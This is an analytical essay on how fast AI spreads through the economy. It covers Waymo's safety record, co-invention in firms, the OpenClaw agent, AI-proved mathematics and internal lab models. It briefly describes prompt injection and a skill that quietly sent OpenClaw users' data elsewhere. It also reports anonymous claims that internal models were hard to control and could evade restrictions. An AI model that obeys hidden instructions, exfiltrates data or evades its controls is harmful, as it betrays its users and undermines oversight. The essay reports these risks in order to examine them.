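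Injuries are easier to study than deaths because they are about 70 times as common. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, counting crashes regardless of fault. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies its cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, and this difference is much too large to be due to chance.

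Waymo's comparison with human drivers uses benchmarks for surface streets, so it is of little use for judging freeway driving. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that the software and vehicles keep changing, so the car on the road today may differ from the one that drove most of the miles in the comparison (Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Each important update therefore makes some of the older evidence less relevant.

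### The construction zones

Waymo tested on freeways for years before it offered passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. In May 2026 some of its cars drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo paused its freeway service across the country and filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter. It began gradually restoring the service in late July.

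The correction did not work well enough. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways, and Waymo again stopped freeway rides everywhere. It then recalled its whole fleet because of how its cars handled closed freeway lanes and because some failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

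This episode fits Narayanan's account closely. Wider use exposed a fault that years of testing had not eliminated, and the state restricted further use because the fault was dangerous. But road works are common, so a better testing programme might have found the problem earlier. The ban slows learning but does not stop it, since Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo can learn from such tests without having any customers. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. An empty car can still encounter situations to learn from, such as a closed lane. The company also did not have to wait for fares to finance its growth, because investors put in $16 billion in early 2026. For self-driving cars, deployment limits the pace of progress more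 than adoption does.

### Do new cities open faster?

Waymo's launches in new cities have become much faster, which suggests that at least some of what its cars learn in one city applies in others. Waymo took about three years in Phoenix to go from driverless tests to a public service. In California, it received its first permit for driverless tests in October 2018 and began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023. In Nashville, it started driverless operations in February 2026 and had a commercial service by September. San Diego and Tampa took only six weeks to go from their first public riders to a service that anyone could use.

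These dates make the change look somewhat larger than it is, because a new city can open with very few cars. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 vehicles in San Francisco but only dozens in Denver and San Antonio. Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* reports that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to offering paid rides within months, but moves much more slowly where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. Waymo does not expect its first riders in Toronto until 2028.

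Still, much of what Waymo's cars learn in one city evidently applies in the next. This weakens any forecast that assumes AI must repeat the same slow learning in every new place. But it does not show that laboratory work could have replaced driving on public roads, because Waymo gained the experience it took to Nashville on public roads elsewhere.

### Cotra's objections

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, questioned the speed limit in an April 2025 debate with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* She described two sources of delay: developers must wait for real-world data, and people may not want to be test subjects while a system makes its mistakes. Narayanan largely agreed with this summary, but added that AI could learn to handle unusual cases, so engineers would not always have to program them by hand. Often, though, AI could learn this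 only by doing real tasks inside real organisations.

Cotra mainly objected that skills may transfer from areas where practice is easy to get. She suggested that 10 million rounds of practice on video games might reduce the number of real examples an AI needs to become a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. If a company could collect 10,000 examples a week, collecting enough would take one week instead of 19 years.

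A reader of Newman's essay noted that teenagers qualify to drive after a few tens of hours of practice, so self-driving cars may have taken decades because the technology was poor, not because learning to drive requires decades of data. This is a fair point, but teenagers have already spent 16 years learning how people and objects move, and they crash more often than older drivers.

Transfer would shorten the time a car needs to learn to drive more than the time needed to show that it is safe. Even a car that learned to drive entirely from games would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to pass the test above, unless regulators accepted simulated miles as evidence. The number of trials required, n ≈ 3/p, falls as the acceptable failure rate p rises. If one failure in a hundred is acceptable, about 300 successful trials in a row are enough, and a coding agent can run those in an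 afternoon. Narayanan made a similar distinction when he told Cotra that the cost of errors matters as well as the difficulty of collecting data.

Cotra also doubted that reliability has to come from working through rare cases. She thought AI systems might lack only one or two abilities, such as noticing their own errors and learning from few examples, and could become reliable quickly once they had them. Her hypothesis has little support so far, since the newer models that Rabanser and colleagues tested on general-assistant tasks were no better at recognising their own failures. Narayanan considers a long delay in closing the gap likely but not logically necessary.

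Cotra's last objection is that the most cautious adopters determine when AI will have changed every job, but she worries about where it will first have explosive consequences. Criminals don't wait for regulatory permission to use AI, and an AI company could use its systems mainly to speed up its own research. Waymo's history can't settle what would happen in these cases, because robotaxis have to operate in public under a regulator's supervision.

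### Can a laboratory replace the world?

Newman reduces the dispute to a prediction that no fast path leads to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice to keep people supervising AI even when removing them would be tempting. He notes that believers in a fast path could start from programming, which an AI can practise in a laboratory, and hope that a superhuman programmer would have general skills useful elsewhere.

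Narayanan said the most convincing evidence against his view would be an AI that relied purely or mostly on laboratory training to learn a real-world skill, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. He also said that a general assistant good enough to use for emails and flights by 2025 or 2026 would greatly change his assessment.

The evidence since then differs by task.

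| Task | What can replace field experience | What still seems to need it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Self-play under complete rules | Nothing |
| Programming | Automatic tests | Faults that nobody tested for |
| Legal research | General training and a searchable database | Clients' unwritten preferences |
| Diagnosis | Simulated patients | Whether real patients do better |
| Driving | Simulation and experience from other cities | New kinds of road; proof that deaths are rare |

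Law is the most difficult case for Narayanan's argument. The best score on Harvey's private legal assignments almost quadrupled between May and November 2026, though better models were only part of the reason. Few law firms could have reorganised in that time. But the assignments start from a prepared file rather than a conversation with a client, and AI companies may have trained their models on work by lawyers, so this is not quite the experiment he proposed.

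The assistant he described has partly arrived. OpenAI's agents for coding and office work grew rapidly in 2026, which would have surprised anyone who expected such products to remain unusable for years. Their popularity doesn't show that people can trust them to book flights unsupervised. Their success is also compatible with the claim that AI must learn by doing, since OpenAI had millions of users to learn from. But it is evidence against the assumption that such learning must be slow. An office agent's mistake usually only wastes someone's time, and the developer can release a corrected version to every user the same day.

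## Tools that users and firms build for themselves

The developer of an office agent can send every user a better version overnight, but somebody in each office still has to decide which tasks to give it, connect it to the firm's files and find out where it fails. This work is co-invention. If AI needs a lot of it, much product development happens after the product goes on sale, during the stage that Narayanan and Kapoor call diffusion.

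### Users as inventors

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard account of general-purpose technologies in 1995. In their theory, each improvement in such a technology gives the sectors that use it more reason to invent their own applications. Those applications enlarge the market for the technology, which encourages its makers to improve it again.

Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein coined the term "co-invention" in a 1996 study of business computing. They found that organisations needed considerable inventive effort to turn a general capability into a working application, as Castellacci (2026) explains in *From the firm- to the application-level*. Tools on the market could not easily reduce this effort because it depended on knowledge of the user's own processes, sector and data.

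The theory and the evidence have different implications for AI. If better models make co-invention more worthwhile, they should speed up the later stages. But if co-invention depends mainly on how complicated the application is, it may stay slow however good the models become.

Other scholars reached similar ideas. Eric von Hippel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported in 1976 that users had invented, built and first tested about 80% of the significant innovations in a sample of scientific instruments. He later defined "lead users" as people who face a need well before most of the market does and expect to benefit greatly from a solution. Everett Rogers used "re-invention" for the degree to which users change an innovation as they adopt and implement it, and concluded that innovations that users change more tend to be adopted faster. James Fleck, who studied industrial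 robots, coined "innofusion" for innovation during diffusion, when people discover what users need while struggling to make the technology work on site.

### OpenClaw

The programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw in late November 2025. It is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram. Users connect it to an existing model, such as Claude or DeepSeek, so OpenClaw is another case of product overhang. They can also add "skills", which are folders of written instructions for a particular task.

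Less than three months later, OpenClaw had 10,000 saved changes from 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, according to Willison (2026). Fortune (2026) reported a peak of 2 million visitors in one week. Users soon adapted it to their own needs. Chinese developers made versions for domestic models and messaging apps, and some freelancers and small businesses used it to find customers.

Stars and visits are poor measures of adoption, because a star is little more than a bookmark. They show that many people were curious, but not how many used the agent for real work.

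OpenClaw also had serious security problems. It is most useful with access to its owner's email, calendar and files, but an attacker can exploit that access by hiding instructions in a message that the agent reads. Cisco security researchers tested a skill written by an outsider and found that it sent data elsewhere without the user's knowledge. One of the project's maintainers warned that OpenClaw was far too dangerous for anyone who could not run a command line. In March 2026 the Chinese authorities restricted its use at banks, state-owned companies and government agencies. A major release in August made it easier to install, but users still had to switch on the sandbox, which isolates untrusted code.

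OpenClaw probably spread quickly in part because Steinberger released it before doing much of the work that a company selling to banks would have to do first. Established companies later took up some of that work. Microsoft's chief executive likened OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May Microsoft was testing a product based on it. Early adoption thus came before much of the product stage. That order may suit lead users who understand the risks, but a hospital could hardly adopt a tool that way.

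### The same tools in two organisations

Most employees who build AI tools are not professional programmers. MIT Sloan's *Why some organizations turn AI experiments into business value* (2026) describes a two-year study of such people at an academic medical centre and a corporate law firm. Both set up secure environments for experiments, trained staff and encouraged them to build applications the whole organisation could use. Teams at the medical centre worked on discharge summaries that patients could understand, while teams at the law firm worked on legal research.

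The medical centre ended up with 141 such applications in use and the law firm with three. At the law firm, more than 80% of the participating experts eventually dropped out. They gradually stopped doing the extra work, which included testing what the AI could do reliably, reviewing its output with colleagues and revising their tools as the models changed, but few openly objected.

The researchers found no meaningful difference in the two organisations' access to technology or in how well AI suited their problems. They attribute the result to differences in support. The medical centre ran regular workshops, gave teams shared standards for judging output, screened projects for risk and assigned technical experts to the most important ones. It also counted the work towards performance reviews and promotion. Many participants at the law firm said that their employer ignored the work in reviews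 and pay decisions.

With only two organisations, we can't be sure that support was the cause. A clinician may check a discharge summary against the patient's record faster than a lawyer can check legal research, which would make the lawyers' experiments more tiresome. The number of applications also doesn't measure how useful each one was. Still, the law firm's experience shows that a good model and willing staff may not be enough.

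Better models presumably made more applications possible, but staff also had more testing and revision to do each time the model changed.

### Engineers from the laboratory

A firm that can't build its own tools can bring in people to help. OpenAI's "forward deployed engineers" work inside customers' organisations, including the tractor maker John Deere. To give farmers useful advice during the planting season, the engineers reviewed hundreds of real examples with agricultural experts, built tests to measure the model's accuracy and used the results to improve it. OpenAI says this helped farmers reduce their use of chemicals by up to 70%, though the typical reduction was presumably smaller.

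In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a separate business for such work, the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion of initial investment. It also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm that would supply about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. A typical project begins with a study of where AI could create the most value. The customer's managers and staff then help choose a few workflows, and the engineers build and test a system that connects OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls.

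This is slow if every customer needs its own team. The new company's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. Suppose each project takes three specialists six months. A staff of 150 could then complete 100 projects a year and would need 20 years to reach 2,000 businesses. Factories faced a similar shortage when they had to wait for architects and engineers who understood electric power.

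OpenAI hopes to avoid this limit by buying more firms and reusing what its engineers learn. The job advertisement *Platform Engineer, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* says the engineers turn what they hear from customers into "repeatable patterns" and lasting products. If the tenth bank can reuse most of what the engineers built for the first, adoption by a few customers will speed up adoption by the rest. OpenAI has not published figures on how much it reuses.

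### How much AI use is co-invention?

Surveys usually ask firms whether they use AI, which puts a bought chatbot in the same category as a redesigned production line. Castellacci proposes classifying individual applications instead, first by whether the organisation bought or built the AI and by whether the use is new to its market or only to itself.

| | New only to the organisation | New to the market |
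|---|---|---|
| AI bought from outside | Adoption | Co-invention |
| AI built in-house | Internalisation | AI innovation |

These four types divide into 36 subtypes according to their purpose (efficiency, better service to customers or citizens, or research) and what the AI does (analyse structured data, interpret images and sound, or generate content).

In one of Castellacci's examples, the consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and gave it access to KPMG's records of past software migrations, including 200,000 pages of internal documents. The difficult part was choosing which of three million documents to include. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants said they saved around 90 minutes a day. KPMG didn't train a model, and its competitors can buy the same assistant but not KPMG's archive.

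Castellacci illustrated the typology with a World Economic Forum report on 33 successful applications, a British register of 141 public-sector tools and an American government inventory of 3,611 applications. Of the 1,140 American applications with enough information to classify, 72% were meant to improve efficiency, 22% to support research and 6% to serve the public or other outside users. These shares are for government agencies and may differ for private firms.

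The American inventory also shows that many users build their own AI. Among applications with a recorded source, agencies bought 37%, built 36% themselves and developed 27% with a mixture of contractors and their own staff. Castellacci infers that most of the in-house work duplicated products already on sale. An agency may have good reason to do this, for example if its sensitive data can't leave its systems.

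Castellacci could not measure how common co-invention is, because none of the three sources records whether an application was new to its market. None of the 44 firm-level studies reviewed in the paper measured it either. The paper's definition of co-invention is also narrower than Bresnahan and Greenstein's. A law firm that spends a year working out how to use AI counts as a plain adopter if a rival did so first, even if the firm had to do all the same work. A count based on this typology would therefore understate how much users invent.

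### Management and firm size

If firms must work out for themselves how to use AI, well-managed ones should find it easier. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *More than just plug and play*, using a British survey that scored firms' management practices in 2020 on a scale from 0 to 1 and asked about their technology in 2023. Firms scored higher if, for example, they tracked performance, set clear targets and promoted people on merit. The main analysis covered 1,292 firms that either used AI or considered it relevant but had not tried it.

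Coyle and colleagues found that firms with a management score 0.1 higher in 2020 were 2.6 percentage points more likely to use AI in 2023, when compared with firms of similar size, age, industry, region and productivity. Roughly a third of the firms in this comparison used AI. The relationship was less than half as strong for cloud computing and not significant for robots, specialised software or specialised equipment. Tracking performance and setting targets predicted AI use best. Among firms with several sites, those that let individual sites introduce new products were about 6 percentage points more likely to use AI, which fits the idea that people close to the work find the best uses.

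AI is less likely to have improved the management scores because they were measured first, though some firms may already have been using AI in 2020. Something else, such as strong competition, could also have led firms both to manage themselves well and to adopt AI. Management also explains little of the variation in adoption, since the whole statistical model accounted for only about 2% of it. The contrast with other technologies may reflect their age. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026) acknowledge in *Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses* that firms adopting a mature technology can get more help from vendors and other users. If this explains the contrast, good management will matter less for AI as it becomes familiar.

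The study may also leave out some of the firms that found co-invention hardest. Its main analysis excludes the half of respondents who said in 2023 that AI was not applicable to their business. Some were surely right, but others may not have found a use for it yet.

Large firms adopt AI more often than small ones. These 2025 figures come from slides that Coyle and colleagues presented in September 2026.

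| Employees | UK firms using AI, 2025 |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | 24.3% |
| 10–49 | 27.2% |
| 50–99 | 35.6% |
| 100–249 | 38.2% |
| 250 or more | 44.4% |

Co-invention could help explain this pattern, because much of its cost is the same for a small firm as for a large one. Suppose AI brings a yearly benefit of b per worker and a subscription costs p per worker, while the firm spends C a year working out and maintaining its uses. A firm with n workers gains from adopting AI if

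n × (b − p) > C, or n > C / (b − p)

With b at £1,000, p at £200 and C at £20,000, AI pays only for firms with more than 25 workers. Making the subscription free lowers that threshold to 20, while halving the cost of co-invention lowers it to 12.5. In this example, cheaper co-invention helps small firms much more than cheaper models do.

### Is AI making co-invention easier?

A language model can help users work out what to do with it, which earlier general-purpose technologies could not. It can write a program, suggest uses for itself or interview a legal team about its standard contract terms, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. AI might therefore remove some of the work that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies. OpenClaw is good evidence that existing models let a single developer start a widely copied product, and the medical centre shows that people outside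 the software industry can build many tools if they have support.

If this help greatly reduced the cost of co-invention, small firms should be catching up. According to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), 28% of British businesses with fewer than ten employees used AI in June 2026, compared with 49% of those with at least 250. The logistic measure used earlier for electric motors, ln(A/(K − A)), with the ceiling K set at 100%, had risen since 2025 by about 0.19 for the smallest firms and 0.18 for the largest. The smallest firms were well behind but moving along the curve at about the same speed. These are survey estimates over a short period, so they could easily miss a small difference in speed.

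Small firms that do adopt AI seem to use it more fully than large firms do. The ONS found that 17% of AI users with fewer than ten employees reported extensive use, compared with 9% of those with at least 250. Small firms were also more likely to use AI to develop new products. But one enthusiastic owner can make a tiny firm an extensive user, and large firms were often unsure how much their staff used AI.

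Other evidence suggests that co-invention is still hard. In earlier ONS research, the most common obstacles to adopting AI included difficulty identifying a use, cost and lack of expertise. By June 2026, 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI, but only a tenth of those used it extensively.

AI seems to have made building a tool much easier than deciding which tool to build, agreeing on what counts as good output and giving people time to test it. The law firm had the technology, but its staff still gave up. Better models are therefore likely to speed up co-invention most where one person can choose the task, build the tool and judge the result, as many programmers and owners of small businesses can.

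### Where does the product stage end?

Co-invention makes it hard to say when a product is finished. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* counts OpenAI's work with John Deere as help with early adoption, but that work was also product development. If a product is finished only once it works in a customer's firm, the product stage ends at a different time for each customer.

An AI company can shorten this work by hiring more engineers or selling better tools, so it partly controls the delay. It has much less control over whether a law firm rewards employees for experimenting.

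Firms can also learn from one another. Castellacci points out that a new use of AI becomes ordinary adoption once competitors copy it. Later adopters can skip much of the search for a good idea, which should speed up diffusion. But a rival that copies KPMG's assistant still has to sort through its own documents.

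## Mathematics and AI research: effects that need few adopters

Once someone has proved a theorem, anyone can use it without first buying a product or reorganising a department. AI can therefore affect mathematics without most of the steps that delay its adoption in firms. AI laboratories also avoid many of these steps, because they can use their own models to develop better ones. If AI's largest effects come from fields like these, slow diffusion elsewhere will not delay them.

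### A disproof in geometry

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid produces many such pairs when scaled correctly. If neighbouring points are 1 apart, every point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². That gives about 6n pairs at distance 5, and shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes that distance 1. Larger grids contain distances that occur even more often, but the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

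On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model replaced the ordinary grid with grids built from more complicated number systems, which contain many more steps of equal length. For infinitely many values of n, its arrangements of n points have at least n^(1+δ) pairs at unit distance, for some fixed δ > 0. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. According to OpenAI (2026), the model was a general-purpose one with no special training for mathematics, and the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

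Mathematicians checked the proof quickly. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to examine it because he knew the number theory, writes that it did not take him long to be convinced. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Litt, Alon, Thomas Bloom and six other mathematicians, explains and simplifies the argument and was ready when OpenAI made its announcement. Bloom had put the problem on a list of the ten best open Erdős problems on 16 April, less than five weeks before the checked disproof appeared.

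It helped that the proof was fairly short and relied on known tools from number theory. Bloom thinks people had missed the proof because a solver had to doubt Erdős, persist with an unpromising construction and know a distant field well. Timothy Gowers was relieved to hear that the model had found a counterexample, since he thought a proof of the conjecture would have needed a major new idea. But he predicted that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

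### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The autumn's results support Gowers's prediction. A square matrix is a table of numbers with n rows and n columns, and the usual way to multiply two of them takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger matrices can be cut into four blocks and multiplied by the same rule repeatedly, which reduces the total to about n^2.81, where the exponent is log₂ 7. The smallest exponent that any method can approach is called ω. Decades of work had reduced the best upper bound on ω to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

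OpenAI published an AI-generated proof in early October 2026 that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof showed that fast methods exist without writing one down. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit method based on OpenAI's idea of getting several polynomial products for the price of fewer. One step of the method obtains c + 2 products from c multiplications, but the polynomials become slightly longer. Repeating the step in enough variables gives any exponent above

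(3/2) × ln(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / ln(1 + 2/c)

The formula gives about 2.367 when c = 10, just below the old record, and about 2.261 when c = 100. When c is very large, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so the formula approaches (3/2) × (3/2) = 9/4.

On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. A faster algorithm would make it possible to keep compressing certain networks that test whether all the items in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than a minimum size that OpenAI proved separately.

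This second proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. People need to check only that the formal statement means what it should, and Maier found that statement short and readable. By 5 December the website Go Check Yourself had rebuilt the Lean proof and passed it through two separate checkers (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

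| Result | Published | Outside check | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof | 20 May | Nine mathematicians, before publication | None |
| ω is at most 9/4 | Early October | Amir Shpilka's exposition and explicit algorithm, 27 October | Three to four weeks |
| ω is exactly 9/4 | 24 November | Outside rebuild of the Lean proof, by 5 December | At most 11 days |

The models must have finished somewhat before publication, so the full time from output to checked result is longer than the last column shows, though probably still only weeks or a few months. Invention had been the slow stage, taking 80 years for Erdős's problem and more than 50 for ω. The last result also counts against the claim that the stages move independently, because a model that can write its proof in Lean speeds up the checking as well.

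### What still has to spread

Checking a proof is much faster than understanding it. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post from the day after the lower bound appeared, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that people may need years to understand the recent solutions. He had never expected proving that ω is greater than 2 to be much easier than resolving P versus NP, the field's most famous open problem.

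The volume of new work adds to the delay. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 groups of problems, some of them 170 to 200 pages long. If a specialist needed a week for each, reading them all would take almost 14 years. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, looked for reusable ideas in 38 of these groups and had an AI do the first reading of each. Xie then used a lemma from one manuscript to extend that manuscript's result about circuit size, so AI can help people absorb AI-generated mathematics. Mistakes also add to readers' work. Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts after somebody found a sign error. None of the three had a Lean proof.

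Specialists can nevertheless absorb a result quickly when they want to use it. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, cites ten papers that extended or simplified the upper bound on ω within two months. As part of this work, *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) extended the bound to every field, meaning every number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and removed some of the most demanding theory from the proof. Zhou's paper appeared within a week of the lower bound and builds on its geometry. These research communities are small, so a few dozen readers may be enough for a result to affect research.

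Bloom gives a "moderated yes" to the harder question of whether mathematicians understand geometry better because of the unit distance result. The construction shows that number theory has more to contribute to such problems than people had suspected, but it provides no powerful new geometric tool.

Practical use is further away. For a million points, n^1.014 is only about 1.2 million, fewer than the roughly two million neighbouring pairs in a plain square grid, so the new guarantee beats the grid only for enormous n. Matrix multiplication is the main operation in neural networks, so a faster method has more obvious uses. With the same overhead as Strassen's algorithm, an algorithm with an exponent of 2.25 would need about 170 times fewer operations for matrices with 10,000 rows. But Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic", because its overhead is so large that it could save work only on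 matrices far bigger than any in use.

The product stage would still require someone to find a version with much less overhead and make it run well on real chips. If they succeeded, adoption might be fast, because most programs rely on a few shared software libraries for matrix multiplication. The maintainers could update those libraries, and millions of users would benefit without deciding anything, as ChatGPT users did when OpenAI improved its default models.

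### Laboratories that use their own models

OpenAI developed the model that solved Erdős's problem, ran it and had the result before anyone outside the company could use the model. A laboratory in this position is inventor, product maker and user at once. It needs no sales team or purchasing committee, and its researchers can give a model access to their own code and experiments. If the model makes a mistake, they can often change the model or the software around it.

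The laboratories' statements indicate heavy use of AI but give only a rough idea of its effect. Cherny has described teams that leave all of their coding to AI, and OpenAI wrote in its May announcement that AI was about to take "a very serious role" in the creative parts of research, above all in AI research. Neither statement shows how much sooner the next model will arrive. As in METR's trials with programmers, people can hand over a lot of work without knowing how much time they save.

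More dramatic evidence came from an Axios report of 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources at or close to the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to a summary in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), the sources described systems far more capable than any public model, including at AI research, and said that some had been difficult or impossible to control even in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal, sell narrower products to a limited set of customers, or stop training stronger models.

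The sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot compare these models with the public ones. But the unit distance result shows that an unreleased model can do important work. A company that keeps such a model internal can still benefit from new theorems, better software and faster research on the next model. It also still faces some of the risks, since the model might evade its restrictions during a test or a thief might copy it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

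This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's benefits and risks come from its deployment. They could reply that a model used inside a laboratory has been deployed, since the laboratory's staff are its users. That reply makes the claim true by definition, but much less reassuring. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that society need not worry so much about the speed of development because people can intervene at many points between a new capability and its effects. Few of those points remain when the developer is the only user. A hospital can refuse to buy a product and a state can withhold a permit, but neither has a say in whether a developer uses a system for its own research.

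Cryptography is a possible example. Aaronson says he is virtually certain, based on several reliable sources, that AI laboratories hold at least one major unpublished result about breaking encryption now in use. He is much less sure what it is. One organisation with such a method, or one thief who stole it, could do harm even if nobody else adopted it. Defending against it could require millions of systems to change their encryption, so slow diffusion of the new encryption would make the danger worse.

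Ordinary software security has the same imbalance. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that security researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, with the help of OpenAI and Google models, and that PHP's developers had issued emergency fixes. A few people with capable tools could find the flaws, but operators of a very large number of websites had to install the fixes.

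### Can AI research speed itself up?

The greatest possible effect of a single adopter is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. The disagreement about it depends largely on what remains slow after AI has taken over part of the research. Suppose AI takes over a share f of the work and does it s times as fast, while the rest goes no faster than before. If the tasks must follow one another, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

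1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the work that AI takes over | Speed-up if AI works 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI's share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

Even if AI did four-fifths of the work instantly, research would speed up only fivefold. In a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, the two camps agree that when AI automates one part of AI research, something else will become the bottleneck, so progress will accelerate but not dramatically.

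They disagree about the bottom of the table. The *AI 2027* group expects AI to automate all AI research, probably within a decade, and progress to accelerate sharply at that point. No slow human task would then remain in the laboratory. Each improvement would also make the AI a better researcher, so s would keep rising. None of this depends on adoption by hospitals or law firms, and according to the statement, laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic openly intend to have AI take over their staff's work as soon as they can.

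Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the slowest tasks are outside the laboratory, since they think fully general AI needs long experience of the real world. On this view f never gets close to 100%, because part of the work is waiting for real-world results. In 2025 they also thought that the field was nowhere near self-improvement and had more unsolved research problems ahead than they had realised. But they grant that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if the field achieves self-improvement.

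Research also faces limits inside the laboratory. If a training run takes three months on all the available chips, a faster researcher cannot finish it in a week. Better ideas could make training more efficient or let researchers learn as much from smaller experiments, but nobody can say in advance how much they would help. For example, an AI found a much better exponent for matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. So far this apparent self-improvement has not made AI any faster, and the lower bound rules out any further improvement in the exponent.

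### Open-ended research

The mathematical results are good evidence that AI can do original work without a long period of practical use first. They also count against an expectation both camps shared in the Asterisk statement, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's model solved Erdős's problem about six months after the statement appeared. The expectation now looks much too cautious, although one could object that mathematics is not a science in the usual sense.

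It is less clear how much this reveals about AI research. A computer can often check whether a proof is valid, so a model can try many approaches and discard the failures. Litt observes that the most productive method so far has been to run AI on whole lists of problems and keep the ones it solves. Parts of AI research are similarly easy to check, such as making a program run faster without changing its output. Other parts are harder to score. Researchers have to choose which question deserves a month of computing, and they may not learn for a long time whether a new training method has made a model more trustworthy.

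Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of progress towards self-improvement use tasks that are easy to verify. In their own test, CRUX, leading agents had to conduct open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

This is more relevant evidence than a theorem, and for now it favours Narayanan and Kapoor. But the CRUX agents used models from before the autumn's releases, and the strongest internal models may be much better. The test also asked AI to do a whole research project. A laboratory could gain a lot from AI that does 80% of the work while people choose the questions and judge the results, although the table suggests that this alone would not cause an explosion. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the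 test with better models and scaffolds, which should show whether the gap closes.

### What the two camps agreed on

Asterisk's statement grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. The three *AI 2027* members who signed it gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for strong AGI, so they expected slower progress than their scenario describes.

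Both camps expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They also said they would not be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. The *AI 2027* group agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that there is a gap between benchmark scores and real usefulness, but thinks the gap is smaller than they do. It also treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence about how soon AI could automate AI research.

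They also agreed on several policies. Because nobody knows how to make AI reliably share human aims, people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it from controlling critical systems, among which they include data centres and AI companies. Developers should be open about their safety measures. Independent auditors should test models during training as well as at the end, and the law should protect employees who report problems. These proposals are in tension with Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to concentrate on deployment, since an audit during training happens before there is a product to deploy.

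Most importantly here, all the signatories agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and possibly catastrophic, whether or not it led to superintelligence. They wanted information about new capabilities and safety incidents to reach the public quickly. A year later, the public learned about the laboratories' strongest models from anonymous employees who spoke to a journalist.

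## The United States economy in separate indicators, 2022 to 2026

Outsiders can't see what AI laboratories do with unreleased models, but they can track how the rest of the economy uses released ones. The United States publishes unusually detailed statistics for this. If invention, product development and diffusion move at different speeds, American figures since ChatGPT's release in 2022 should show it.

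Many arguments about AI progress draw conclusions about one stage from evidence about another. Narayanan's World Bank slides avoid this by using a different kind of measurement for each stage.

| Step | Measurement | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Benchmarks | Whether models can do more than before | Whether real work resembles the test |
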